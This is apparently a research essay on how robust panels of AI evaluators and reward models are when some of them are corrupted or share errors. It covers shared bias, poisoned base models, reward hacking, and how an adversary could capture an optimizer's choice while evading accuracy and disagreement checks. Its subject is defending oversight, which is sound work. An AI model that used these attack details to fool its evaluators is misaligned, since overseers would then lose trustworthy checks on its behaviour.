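- In the *graded* model, options vary in how deceptive they are. Each has its own error probability π, and the honest sources err independently with that probability. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of AI trading signals, uses this model and draws π from a beta distribution with parameters p(1 − ρ)/ρ and (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ, which here are 0.075 and 1.425. Most options fool almost nobody, and a few fool almost everyone.
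- In the *all-or-nothing* model, which comes from Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, a fixed share of options fools every honest source, and errors on the rest are independent. An error rate of 5% and a correlation of 0.4 require that about 2.1% of bad options fool everyone and that each source errs on 3% of the others.

The chance that a bad option gets five approvals is then:

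| Corrupted sources | Independent errors | Graded | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 30 | 1 in 48 |
| 1 | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 48 |
| 2 | 1 in 270 | 1 in 19 | 1 in 47 |
| 3 | 1 in 31 | 1 in 13 | 1 in 30 |
| 4 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 6 |

With shared errors, an optimizer that examines 50 bad options will probably find one that passes even if no source is corrupted. Corrupting one or two sources adds little to that chance, because most of the options that pass are ones the honest sources would wrongly approve anyway. With four corrupted sources, shared errors help the designer. The adversary needs only one honest source to make a mistake, and when mistakes cluster on a few options, more options have none.

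Requiring unanimity helps in the graded model but not in the all-or-nothing model. With no corrupted sources, a bad option gets all nine approvals about once in 350 times in the first model, but still once in 48 in the second. If errors were independent, this would happen about once in 500 billion times.

Chen proves that for three or more models, error rates and pairwise correlations can't determine how often all the models fail together, so that rate has to be measured directly. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 math problems, and all of them failed on 17, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The best single model solved only 83.6% of the problems, so some of the 17 may reflect faults in the answer key or the automatic grading, which would make every model appear to fail.

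The format of the questions also mattered. For each of 79 graduate-level science questions, at least one model chose the right answer from a list. When the models had to write their own answers, they all failed on the same 10 questions. An optimizer's search is more like writing an answer, because it rarely has a short list of plans to choose from.

### Why disagreement can't reveal shared error

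When sources give scores instead of votes, a designer might hope to detect shared errors by watching how much the sources disagree. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why this fails. In the simplest version of their analysis, judge j's error on an option is c + uⱼ. Every judge shares the part c, and the parts uⱼ are independent of c and of each other. With J judges:

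- the variance of the panel's average error is Var(c) + Var(u)/J
- the average squared distance between a judge's score and the panel's mean is Var(u)·(J − 1)/J

Averaging removes most of the individual error u but none of the shared error c, while disagreement depends only on u. If nine judges each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, then Var(c) is 0.4 and Var(u) is 0.6. The error of their average has a variance of 0.467, and adding more judges could never bring it below 0.4. A panel that disagrees a lot can therefore still have a reliable average, and a panel can agree closely because all its members make the same mistake.

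More sophisticated analysis of the scores can't find c either. To prove this, Afrin and Shihab add an amount h to each option's true quality and subtract it from every judge's error on that option, which leaves every score the same. The amounts can be anything that averages zero across the options. For example, three judges who score a plan 7, 8 and 9 may be nearly right about a plan worth 8, or all badly wrong about a plan worth 2. This resembles the mirror argument, with honest mistakes in place of an adversary.

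A designer therefore needs some outside measure of quality, such as a trusted reviewer or a test with known answers. Any errors in that measure look exactly like errors that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two outside measures whose errors are unrelated. The designer calculates the judges' apparent errors against each measure, then takes the covariance between the two sets, which cancels the measures' own errors. But on a set of math problems, 80 pairs of answers yielded no useful guarantee, and Afrin and Shihab estimate that a precise one would take about 100,000 pairs.

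### How much a longer search can cost

Afrin and Shihab also limit how much quality an optimizer can lose by choosing the highest-scoring of K candidates. Let qₖ be the true quality of candidate k and zₖ the panel's average error on it. They assume that large errors are no more likely than under a bell curve with variance v. The proof has three steps:

1. The optimizer picks the candidate with the highest q + z, so its pick has at least as high a total as the truly best candidate. The quality it loses is therefore at most the difference between the two errors, which is at most the highest z minus the lowest.
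2. For any λ > 0, e raised to the power λ·(highest z) is at most the sum of the K terms e^(λzₖ), and each term has an expected value of at most e^(λ²v/2). Taking logarithms, the expected highest z is at most (log K)/λ + λv/2.
3. Choosing λ = √(2 log K/v) turns this into √(2v log K). The same limit applies to how far the lowest z falls below zero.

The expected loss, or *regret*, is therefore at most 2√(2v log K). For nine judges whose errors have a standard deviation of one point and a correlation of 0.4, this limit is 4.1 points with 100 candidates and 7.2 points with a million. If the errors were independent, the limits would be 2.0 and 3.5 points. With a million candidates, adding infinitely many judges with the same correlation would lower the limit only from 7.2 to 6.6 points. In 120 simulated settings, the average loss never exceeded 12% of the limit.

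Regret grows slowly with K, but it can still be enough for capture. Suppose nine sources score plans from 0 to 10 and the optimizer uses the mean. The honest sources all give a good plan 7, and their scores for each bad plan vary around its true value of 2 with a standard deviation of one point. If honest scores were exact, two corrupted sources couldn't capture the mean, and three could force a tie. With errors, two corrupted sources can succeed by giving a bad plan 10 and the good plan 0. The good plan then totals 49, so the bad plan wins if its seven honest scores total more than 29, which means the honest sources overrate it by more than 2.14 points on average. If their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, this happens to about one bad plan in 140 million. If the errors have a correlation of 0.4, it happens to about one in 950, and a search of a few thousand plans will probably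 find one.

The regret limit also covers a search that learns from earlier scores, but only if the judges' errors on each new candidate still meet the proof's assumptions. An AI that trains against the same judges for a long time may learn to produce the outputs they overrate, in which case the limit no longer holds.

### A shared bias survives averaging

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about training in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. They study a standard method that rewards a language model for high scores and penalizes it for moving away from its original behavior. In the ideal solution, each response's probability is its original probability times e^(r/λ), up to a constant, where r is its reward and λ is the penalty's strength.

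If a developer draws n reward models independently from some distribution, such as by repeating training runs, and trains an AI on their average, the AI's true quality approaches that of an AI trained on the average of the whole distribution as n grows. The remaining gap shrinks as 1/√n, so using 900 reward models instead of 9 reduces it about tenfold. If the errors average out to zero, the result is the AI that the true reward would have produced. If the reward models share a bias, the result is the best AI according to the biased reward, and adding more reward models makes this outcome more certain.

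A weaker penalty makes a shared bias more damaging. If every reward model overrates a response by 1 point, that response becomes e^(1/λ) times as likely relative to others, which is about 7 times when λ is 0.5 and about 22,000 times when λ is 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use their result to explain why training in earlier experiments exploited mistakes that a whole ensemble shared.

### Counting sources by their origins

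Sources may also share an ancestor and inherit its mistakes. Developers usually build reward models from general language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues studied ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma, two families of open models. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a model built on Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while one built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The researchers traced the difference to the original language models and found it "surprisingly durable" when they trained their own reward models.

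They didn't test deliberate tampering. But if ordinary biases survive this training, a bias that someone planted in the original model might survive too, and it would then appear in every reward model built on that model.

The relevant count is therefore the number of separate origins an adversary must corrupt. Suppose nine sources are built from three base models, three from each, and sources with the same base always make the same mistakes. Each group wrongly approves a bad option 5% of the time, independently of the other groups. A bad option then gets five approvals only if at least two groups err, which happens with probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 1 in 140. The average correlation between two sources is 0.25, because 9 of the 36 pairs share a base, and the effective number of judges is exactly 3.

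An adversary who corrupts one base model gains three sources. A bad option then passes if either of the other groups makes a mistake, which happens about 1 time in 10. Corrupting a second base gives the adversary six sources and guarantees capture. Capturing a panel that seems to require five break-ins therefore takes only two, or one and a short search. If five of the nine sources descended from the same base, one break-in would be enough.

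### Measuring diversity

Choosing models from different companies, the simplest way to diversify a panel, helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same family than between other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. *SynthAVE* (2026) found a larger difference among 21 judges, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, but the panel was still equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges.

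How often two models are wrong together depends on each model's error rate as well as on the correlation between their errors. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read from 15 models' internal activity whether each model treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more independent judge may therefore be no improvement if it makes more mistakes.

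Mixing strong and weak models had a larger effect on independence in the tests by Hossain and colleagues. Adding five weaker open models to six leading ones raised the panel's equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% that GPT, Claude and Grok achieved alone. On a second dataset, the mixed panel did better, by 71.3% to 68.0%.

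A designer who has trusted answers to some questions can measure error correlations directly, but the average correlation may hide important cases. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found that some pairs of models err together more often on bad items than on good ones. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation can fall even as majority votes become less reliable. A few judges with a common backdoor could produce this pattern.

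Contradictions can reveal some shared errors even without trusted answers. Gorbett and colleagues give two models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same claim with "larger". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. On three datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, and this method could prove that at least 2% to 11% were. But the method can't distinguish two models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one from two models that are right, so it can prove that shared errors exist but not that they are rare.

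*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measures model diversity from ordinary writing. It compresses two models' responses together and separately, and treats the models as similar if compressing the responses together saves a lot of space, after adjusting for length and the mix of characters. Across 38 models, pairs that differed more by this measure gave the same wrong answers somewhat less often. Panels of five chosen for diversity gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable panels. Choosing panels this way helps against accidental errors, but an adversary could make a corrupted model look diverse by changing how it writes.

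An outside check can help even if it barely changes the effective number of judges. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, studied panels that judge code and can also run tests on it. Replacing one judge's vote with the test result can change a decision only when the margin is a single vote. Doing this on the 16% of questions with that margin raised accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%, although using the tests alone gave 87.6%.

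In the nine-source example, suppose no source is corrupted and a trusted reviewer examines every option that passes by exactly five votes to four. The share of passed bad options that the reviewer sees depends on how errors cluster. It is about 97% if errors are independent, about a third under the graded model, and almost zero under the all-or-nothing model, because options that every source wrongly approves pass nine to zero. The reviewer should therefore also examine some unanimous decisions.

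Engineers faced the same problem decades ago with critical software. One approach was to have separate teams write versions of a program and let the versions vote, on the assumption that they would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Course notes from the University of Washington summarize their finding as "similar errors often arise in independently implemented versions". Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence when the required failure rate is extremely low.

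The more options an optimizer searches, the lower the failure rate must be. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 30,000 bad options pass, a designer would have to test about 90,000 bad options and see none pass. Justifying a search of a million options would take millions of tests. The test options would also have to resemble those the optimizer will find.

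## Can a less aggressive choice raise the number?

A designer who can't make the sources more reliable can still change how the optimizer uses the aggregator's scores. Apart from consensus sampling, the methods so far mostly pick the option with the highest combined score. Demski argues in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that resisting an adversary seems to require some randomness, as it does in many games. He also argues that an AI should optimize less hard when it is less sure of its objective.

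### Half the gap is enough

Karmakar and colleagues prove that when an optimizer picks the highest-scoring option, errors slightly larger than half the gap between the top two scores can completely reverse its choice. If a good plan has a mean score of 0.60 and a harmful one 0.56, errors just above 0.02 are enough. In a panel of 100 sources that all agree on these scores, corrupting four can reverse the choice.

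The alternative they analyze is *softmax*, which draws an option at random with probability proportional to e^(score/T). T is called the temperature, and a higher T makes the choice more even. In their system, an option's score is the sum of its comparisons with each of the other candidates. If errors change the underlying scores by at most δ, the share of probability that moves from some options to others is at most

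2(N − 1)L·δ/(T·s),

where N is the number of candidates, L is the steepest slope of the comparison function and s measures the scorers' uncertainty. With N = 7, T = 8, L = 0.4 and s = 1, errors of 0.1 move at most 6% of the probability. With 1,000 candidates, the limit is above 100% and guarantees nothing.

Softmax is stable partly because it always gives the harmful plan some probability. If the optimizer applies softmax directly to the two mean scores, with a temperature of 0.05, it picks the harmful plan 31% of the time before any corruption. Four corrupted sources raise this to 51%. For an optimizer that always picks the plan with the higher mean score, they raise it from 0% to 100%.

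Karmakar and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem when their system sometimes continued with slightly harmful text where it should have deflected the request. They suggest discarding candidates above a harm threshold before drawing one. A protected default can serve the same purpose if the optimizer discards every option that scores below it.

Softmax works worse when the list of options is long. At a temperature of 0.05, if one option out of a million scores 0.2 above all the others, it is 55 times as likely as any one of them, but its chance of being chosen is only about 1 in 18,000. An adversary who can add options could list the harmful plan many times. Softmax therefore needs something that makes most bad options unlikely from the start.

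### Staying close to a base policy

That something can be a *base policy*, a trusted way of generating options, such as a language model before any training on rewards. Let p₀(x) be the probability that the base policy produces option x, and let A(x) be the option's mean score from n sources, each between 0 and 1. The optimizer picks x with probability

P(x) = p₀(x)·e^(A(x)/β)/Z,

where Z is the sum of p₀(y)·e^(A(y)/β) over all options y. This has the same form as the ideal result of penalized training, with β as the strength of the penalty. A short derivation limits what corrupted sources can do:

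1. Each source has a weight of 1/n in the mean, and its score can change by at most 1. Corrupting m sources therefore changes any A(x) by at most m/n = ε.
2. The numerator of P(x) grows by a factor of at most e^(ε/β).
3. Every term in Z shrinks by a factor of at most e^(ε/β), so Z does too.
4. P(x) therefore grows by a factor of at most e^(2ε/β).

The same limit applies to any group of options, such as all the harmful ones. With 5% of the sources corrupted, the factor is e², or about 7, when β is 0.05, and e¹⁰, or about 22,000, when β is 0.01. If the uncorrupted optimizer would do something harmful once in a million choices, the corrupted one would do so at most about 7 times in a million when β is 0.05, and at most about 22,000 times in a million, or 2.2% of the time, when β is 0.01.

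A more robust aggregator lowers the factor, because the derivation depends only on how far the adversary can move the combined scores. Suppose the sources form a large panel, the adversary controls a random 5% of them, and the honest scores for each option follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The adversary can then move the median by at most about 0.0066. With β at 0.01, the factor falls from 22,000 to less than 4.

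A larger β means a smaller gain in average score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that moving from the base policy to this one raises the average score by β times the sum of two KL divergences, which measure how far each policy is from the other. If the base policy's scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the gain G is σ²/β. With σ at 0.05, G is 0.05 when β is 0.05 and 0.25 when β is 0.01. In terms of G, the limit on the adversary's factor is e^(2εG/σ²), so each additional 0.05 of average score in this example multiplies the limit by about 7.

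The base policy also limits the influence of honest sources. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning response at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With β at 1, the trained model still gives the left-leaning response about 77% of the time. If the designer exaggerates the scores to 0 and 3, that share falls to 31%.

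If the designer knows the user's true preferences, the best exaggeration provably gives the maximum score B to every response above a certain threshold and 0 to every response below it. With corrupted sources, a hard threshold brings back some of the old instability, because a small change can raise a response's score from 0 to B and make it up to e^(B/β) times as likely relative to others, which is a factor of 20 in the example.

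A large β doesn't correct the scores either. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that optimizing less hard can't fix an unreliable reward signal. If the adversary controls every source, the derivation guarantees only that no option becomes more than e^(1/β) times as likely as under the base policy. That limit is about 485 million when β is 0.05.

### Quantilizers

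A *quantilizer* has a much better guarantee for that case. Jessica Taylor proposed it while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, which might weight each action by how likely a human is to take it.

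The quantilizer divides the base probability of each action in the top fraction by q and gives the others a probability of zero. (An action on the border gets something in between.) So no action or group of actions can become more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution. Corrupted sources can change which actions make up the top fraction, but not q or the base probabilities, so the limit holds even if the adversary controls every source.

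A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of actions has an expected harm at most 10 times that of the base distribution, for any kind of harm the designer failed to anticipate. No other method with this guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. Any such method can give an action at most 10 times its base probability, so it does best by giving that much to the highest-ranked actions until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

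The table shows how much performance is lost if the base distribution's scores follow a bell curve and 1 in 10,000 of its actions is harmful.

| Fraction q | Average score, in standard deviations above the base average | Highest possible chance of a harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.0001% | 4.9 | Certain |

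Each tenfold reduction in q makes the worst case ten times worse but raises the score by less than the previous reduction did. The 1/q limit also applies to good actions. If one action in a million is a brilliant plan, a quantilizer with q at 0.1% picks such a plan at most once in 1,000 tries.

Quantilizing also doesn't make blocking harder. An adversary who controls the aggregator can reverse the ranking, and with q at 1% the quantilizer then picks from the worst 1% of ordinary actions, 2.7 standard deviations below average. These actions may be useless but not disastrous.

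### How much depends on the base distribution

A commenter on Demski's essay objected that most possible actions are unlike anything the AI has had feedback on, so most of the top 1% could be too. They added that if we ranked every possible arrangement of Earth's atoms by our values, even most of the top 1% would be nearly worthless.

Demski replied that the base distribution covers actions or plans, not arrangements of atoms. Even a robot that sends random commands to its motors doesn't steer the planet into a random configuration. The designer is also supposed to choose a base distribution that rarely produces unfamiliar situations. This works if the quantilizer's own actions are the main thing that could create such situations, for instance because no other AI is as powerful. Demski didn't say these assumptions were entirely reasonable.

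The reply answers the objection as stated, but it makes safety depend on the base distribution. If 2% of the base distribution's actions are harmful and q is 1%, an adversary who controls the scores can make the quantilizer choose a harmful action every time. An adversary who controls the base distribution may not need to corrupt any sources. If the designer uses one language model both as the base and as the starting point for the reward models, a single break-in could corrupt the base and all the reward models.

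Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee further. Suppose an AI makes 20 decisions, each between two actions that are equally likely under the base distribution, and quantilizes each one with q at 50%. It always takes the higher-scoring action, so the scores determine the entire sequence, which the base distribution would have produced about one time in a million. Quantilizing over complete 20-step plans would keep the factor at 2, but the designer would need a base distribution for complete plans.

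MIRI notes that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games and in cases where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. If the large benefits and large harms in the base distribution roughly cancel, a quantilizer might multiply the harms without keeping the benefits.

A less ambitious AI might build a ruthless optimizer to do its job. MIRI points out that a quantilizer is unlikely to do this if that action is rare in the base distribution. But as tools for building powerful AI become common, ordinary people might use them more often, which would raise the action's probability in the base distribution.

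### Best-of-N sampling

*Best-of-N sampling*, which developers already use, has the same guarantee. It draws N responses from a base model and returns the one with the highest score, so it can return a harmful response only if at least one of the draws is harmful. If each draw is harmful with probability p, the chance of returning a harmful response is at most Np, no matter who controls the scores. With 16 draws and p at 1 in 10,000, that chance is at most 1 in 625.

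This caution seems to reduce the score only slightly for a given distance from the base model. In tests on safety and summarization, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-N came close to the highest average score possible at the same KL divergence, while three common training methods fell well short. The drawback is the computation required, since the model has to write N responses for every one it returns.

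Too large an N can lower the true reward even without an adversary. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term *hacking threshold* for the point where this begins. It also describes a soft version of best-of-N that draws N responses and picks one at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely to be picked.

If the soft version uses softmax with temperature β on a mean of scores between 0 and 1, both earlier limits apply. A harmful response can't become more than N times as likely as under the base model. Corruption also can't raise its chance by more than a factor of e^(2ε/β) for any given set of N draws, so the same limit holds after averaging over all possible draws. The first limit holds even if the whole panel is corrupted, and the second is often tighter when only a few sources are.

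### Drawing one source at random

Strawberry calm suggested that QACI randomize over objectives instead of options, by drawing one hypothesis according to its probability and maximizing its utility function alone. The chance of drawing a corrupted source is then exactly ε, and doesn't depend on how strongly the honest sources prefer the good plan, whether scores have limits, or whether sources use the same scale. But if a corrupted source is drawn, the optimizer chooses whichever of all the options that source scores highest.

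If each independent draw has a chance ε of capture, the chance of at least one capture in k draws is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε at 5% and 20 draws, this is about 64%. Strawberry calm favors drawing once and keeping the result, which leaves the chance at 5%, but a bad draw then corrupts every decision. The expected number of captured decisions out of 20 is one either way.

Drawing once is safer if one captured decision is enough for disaster, but if it takes at least four, redrawing lowers the chance of disaster to 1.6%. This holds only if a captured decision can't influence later draws, and an AI pursuing a corrupted objective might well use the first decision it controls to cancel them.

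When scores range from 0 to 1, the capture threshold for a mean implies that an adversary with 5% of the sources can never make averaging choose an option that the honest sources rate, on average, more than 0.053 below their favorite. In the worst case, a random draw has a 5% chance of choosing an option they rate a full point below it. If the honest sources all share one objective, the expected loss is at most about 0.05 under either method, but averaging can lose about that much every time, while a random draw loses nothing at least 95% of the time.

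Averaging is better when the main danger is a catastrophe that honest sources rate far below the best plan, and a random draw is better when even a small loss in score is unacceptable. If scores run from human extinction to a flourishing galaxy, the deaths of a million people might lower a score by much less than 0.053, so an adversary with 5% of the weight could cause those deaths every time under averaging. Under a random draw, it could cause them at most 5% of the time, but there would also be up to a 5% risk of extinction. If scores have no limits, one corrupted source captures the average, so a random draw is clearly safer.

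Even when the draw lands on an honest source, it misses compromises that every source would rate nearly as highly as its own favorite, and it doesn't average out errors. With a million candidates, the limit on expected regret was 7.2 points for the nine judges with correlated errors, but it is 10.5 for one such judge.

A designer can also combine a random draw with a quantilizer. If honest sources never place harmful actions in the top fraction, a harmful choice requires drawing a corrupted source and then picking a harmful action from its top fraction. Suppose ε is 5%, q is 1% and 1 in 10,000 actions under the base distribution is harmful. With a corrupted source, the quantilizer picks a harmful action at most 1% of the time (1 in 10,000 divided by q), so the overall chance is at most 5% × 1%, or 1 in 2,000.

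### The running example

The table gives the chance of choosing the harmful plan in the running example, with the default fixed at 5. Every rule except the random draw uses the mean. Softmax has a temperature of 1 point. The "even base" gives all three options the same probability. The "cautious base" gives the harmful plan a probability of 1 in 1,000 and splits the rest equally between the other two. The quantilizer uses the cautious base and a q of 10%.

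| Corrupted sources | Highest mean | Softmax, even base | Softmax, cautious base | Quantilizer | One random source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3% | 0.0005% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 5% | 0.01% | 0% | 20% |
| 2 | 0% | 35% | 0.1% | 0% | 40% |
| 3 | 100% | 81% | 0.9% | 1% | 60% |
| 4 | 100% | 96% | 5% | 1% | 80% |
| 5 | 100% | 99% | 23% | 1% | 100% |

With an even base, softmax does worse than picking the highest mean when fewer than three sources are corrupted. Discarding options that score below the default would prevent this, because the harmful plan's mean is then below the default's score of 5.

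If the designer can accept a 1% chance of the harmful plan, the random draw withstands no corrupted sources, picking the highest mean withstands two, softmax with the cautious base withstands three, and the quantilizer withstands all five. But if the base gives the harmful plan a probability of 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000, three corrupted sources are enough to make the quantilizer choose it every time.

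## What have experiments with bad evaluators found?

Nearly all the thresholds so far come from proofs and worked examples. Researchers have run experiments on parts of the problem, some with evaluators they corrupted on purpose and others with evaluators that were merely imperfect. Most of the experiments with deliberate corruption measure how accurate a panel's scores are, but don't let an optimizer search for the highest-scoring option.

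### Panels of AI judges

Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, corrupted the ratings of three-judge panels drawn from 13 open AI models. Each judge rated responses on up to five attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness. They combined the ratings with a mean, a separate median for each attribute, or a geometric median. The geometric median's weakness with long lists of options doesn't arise here, because each rating has at most five dimensions, one per attribute.

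The researchers corrupted individual ratings rather than whole judges. Each judge's rating of a response had a probability r of being replaced with a bad one, and they varied r from 0% to 50%. Two bad ratings out of three are enough to defeat all three rules. The probability that at least two are bad is 3r²(1 − r) + r³, which is about 3% when r is 10%, 22% when it is 30% and 35% when it is 40%.

The results depended heavily on the kind of bad rating:

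- **Wild numbers, often far outside the scale.** With r at 40%, the mean's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was about 4,951 on a dataset with a scale from 0 to 4. The geometric median's was about 9.2, and the ordinary median did about as well.
- **Random extremes.** Each attribute got either the lowest or the highest score at random. With r at 30%, one panel had an error of about 1.45 with the mean and 1.18 with the geometric median.
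- **All zeros, or the correct rating reversed.** The mean and the geometric median stayed within 0.3 points of each other in the panel tested most fully.

The first result is less impressive than it looks, because even an error of 9.2 is larger than ratings between 0 and 4 could produce. Forcing every rating into that range would have helped more than changing the rule. The second result is better evidence for the geometric median, since those ratings were all within range. Acharya and colleagues also point out that the panel, whose judges have 38 billion parameters in total, beat a single judge with 675 billion parameters and an error of 1.55. But they corrupted 30% of the large judge's ratings too, and there were no other judges' ratings to offset them.

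Without corruption, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's. When the researchers added unbiased noise instead of bad ratings, the mean did slightly better than the geometric median. Some judges also failed without any attack. The smallest judge produced no readable rating for 33% of the samples in a multilingual dataset, and the software recorded these failures as zeros.

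### Why accuracy doesn't measure capture

None of these attacks favors a particular response. Suppose a large panel rates responses from 0 to 4, and a share r of the ratings is bad. If an honest judge would give a response s, its expected mean is:

- (1 − r)s if the bad ratings are zeros
- (1 − r)s + 2r if they are random extremes
- (1 − 2r)s + 4r if they are reversed

When r is below one half, a response with a higher s always gets a higher mean rating. With 30% of ratings reversed, for example, a response worth 4 gets a mean of 2.8 and a response worth 1 gets 1.6. The errors can be large, but an optimizer would still tend to pick the same response as it would if no ratings were reversed. A small panel might choose wrongly by chance.

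An adversary can also capture a panel while barely affecting its accuracy. Suppose a panel takes the median of three judges' ratings and is off by 1 point on each of 1,000 responses. Two corrupted judges rate honestly except on one worthless response, which they give a 4. The panel's error on that response becomes 4 points, but its typical error rises only from 1.00 to about 1.01. An optimizer would choose the worthless response unless another response also scored 4. A test that reports only average error would almost certainly miss this attack.

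### Malicious evaluators on an open network

*Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies networks in which anyone can run an AI model or an evaluator. The evaluators score each output from 0 to 10, and the combined score helps determine what the model's operator earns. The researchers used five evaluators and 2,000 outputs from five language models to simulate attacks in which some evaluators changed their scores.

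One of the five evaluators was bad even before any attack. Its scores correlated at −0.49 with a measure of how closely outputs matched reference answers, so it tended to prefer worse outputs. The mean of all five evaluators' scores correlated with that measure at 0.58, the trimmed mean at 0.73 and the median at 0.75. The best single evaluator also reached 0.75, so using the median worked about as well as knowing in advance which evaluator to trust.

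In the attack simulations, the network drew three of the five evaluators at random for each output. This table shows how the average payment changed when four of the five were malicious:

| Attack | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Add random noise | −1.1% | −0.5% |
| Make occasional large changes | −2.2% | −0.8% |
| Raise every score | +39.3% | +44.9% |
| Lower every score | −52.1% | −57.2% |

The median did worse than the mean against the two coordinated attacks because any three evaluators included at most one honest one. A median can ignore a single honest score, while a mean gives it a third of the weight. The trimmed mean of three scores is their median, so it had the same results.

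Drawing a random subset also makes a panel easier to attack. If two of five evaluators are malicious, a median of all five is still taken over an honest majority, but a random draw of three includes both malicious evaluators 30% of the time. If three of the five are malicious, they form a majority of the draw 70% of the time.

Tian and colleagues also tried raising an evaluator's weight whenever its score was within 5 points of the combined score. The results were almost identical to those from using the mean. Evaluators usually differed from the combined score by only 1 or 2 points, so almost every weight could rise to its maximum. Even with a stricter cutoff, four malicious evaluators out of five would largely determine the combined score used to judge each evaluator's honesty.

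Nothing was optimized against the combined scores here either. An attack that adds the same amount to every score inflates payments without making any output look better than another.

### An attacker who knows the rule

Jiang (2026), in *Median Temporal Ensembling*, measured whether simulated robots completed their tasks, which is closer to what a designer cares about. Each robot's controller repeatedly predicts a short series of movements. These series overlap, so at any moment the controller has about seven or eight predictions for the next movement. Controllers usually combine these predictions with a weighted mean, but Jiang instead took the median of each component of the movement. The predictions come from one controller at different times, so they aren't separate objectives, but the mathematics of combining them is the same.

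An attacker altered the camera images behind some of the predictions. In a task that involved moving a can, with three out of every seven predictions attacked, the robot succeeded 33.5% of the time using the mean of the predictions and 67.5% using the median, over 200 pairs of trials. Across 25 combinations of task, settings and attack, the median was never worse than the mean and was significantly better in 15. In 53,704 time steps when fewer than half the predictions were corrupted, the median always stayed within the range of the uncorrupted ones, as theory predicts. The mean left that range in 81% to 93% of such steps.

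Jiang also tested an idealized attacker who knew the rule and replaced each corrupted proposal with whatever moved the median furthest within that range. The table gives the robot's success rate against two versions of this attack, one that made the largest possible change at each step separately and one that kept pushing in the same direction.

| Task | Corrupted predictions in every seven | Largest change at each step | Steady push in one direction |
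|---|---|---|---|
| Move a can | 2 | 97.5% | 96.0% |
| Move a can | 3 | 95.5% | 88.0% |
| Fit a nut onto a peg | 3 | 83.5% | 65.0% |

Without an attack, the robot succeeded 100% of the time at the first task and 98% at the second. A minority can do real damage without pushing the median outside the honest range, especially if many small changes add up. When an optimizer makes a series of decisions, the total error may be large even if the error in each decision is limited.

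The success rate of 95.5% is higher than the 67.5% in the main test because the idealized attack covers only what can happen within the honest range, while the main attack wasn't limited to that range. The main attack's bursts of three corrupted predictions came about every seven predictions, so a group of eight could include part of a second burst. By this arithmetic, four of the eight were corrupted in about a fifth of time steps, and in those steps the median was not guaranteed to stay within the honest range.

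The median gave no protection when every proposal was wrong in the same way. Jiang placed a specially designed patch in the robot's view, which shifted all the overlapping predictions by about the same amount. The robot's success rate fell to 19% with either rule, and their outcomes differed in only three of 200 pairs of trials. A stronger patch cut success to 4%. Of two monitors that looked for disagreement between predictions, one never raised an alarm and the other did so in only 2% of trials. Comparing the proposals with each other couldn't reveal the problem, as with the errors that AI judges share.

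Results can also depend heavily on the attacker's effort. An alternative defense, which trained the robot's vision system to ignore the patch, recovered 44% of the lost success against a published attack, but only 7% after Jiang raised one of the attack's settings. The median was tested separately, against an attacker who altered only some of the images. It recovered 75% to 82% of the lost success, even when the attacker had ten times as many steps to improve each alteration. Neither study of AI evaluators searched for the most damaging attack in this way, so their results may be optimistic.

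### Poisoned reward models

A direct test of capture would train an AI against the combined score of several reward models, some of them poisoned to favor a particular harmful behavior. It would then measure how often the AI showed that behavior under each rule as the number of poisoned models rose. None of the studies described here does this, and a brief search of recent work found no published experiment that does, though one may exist.

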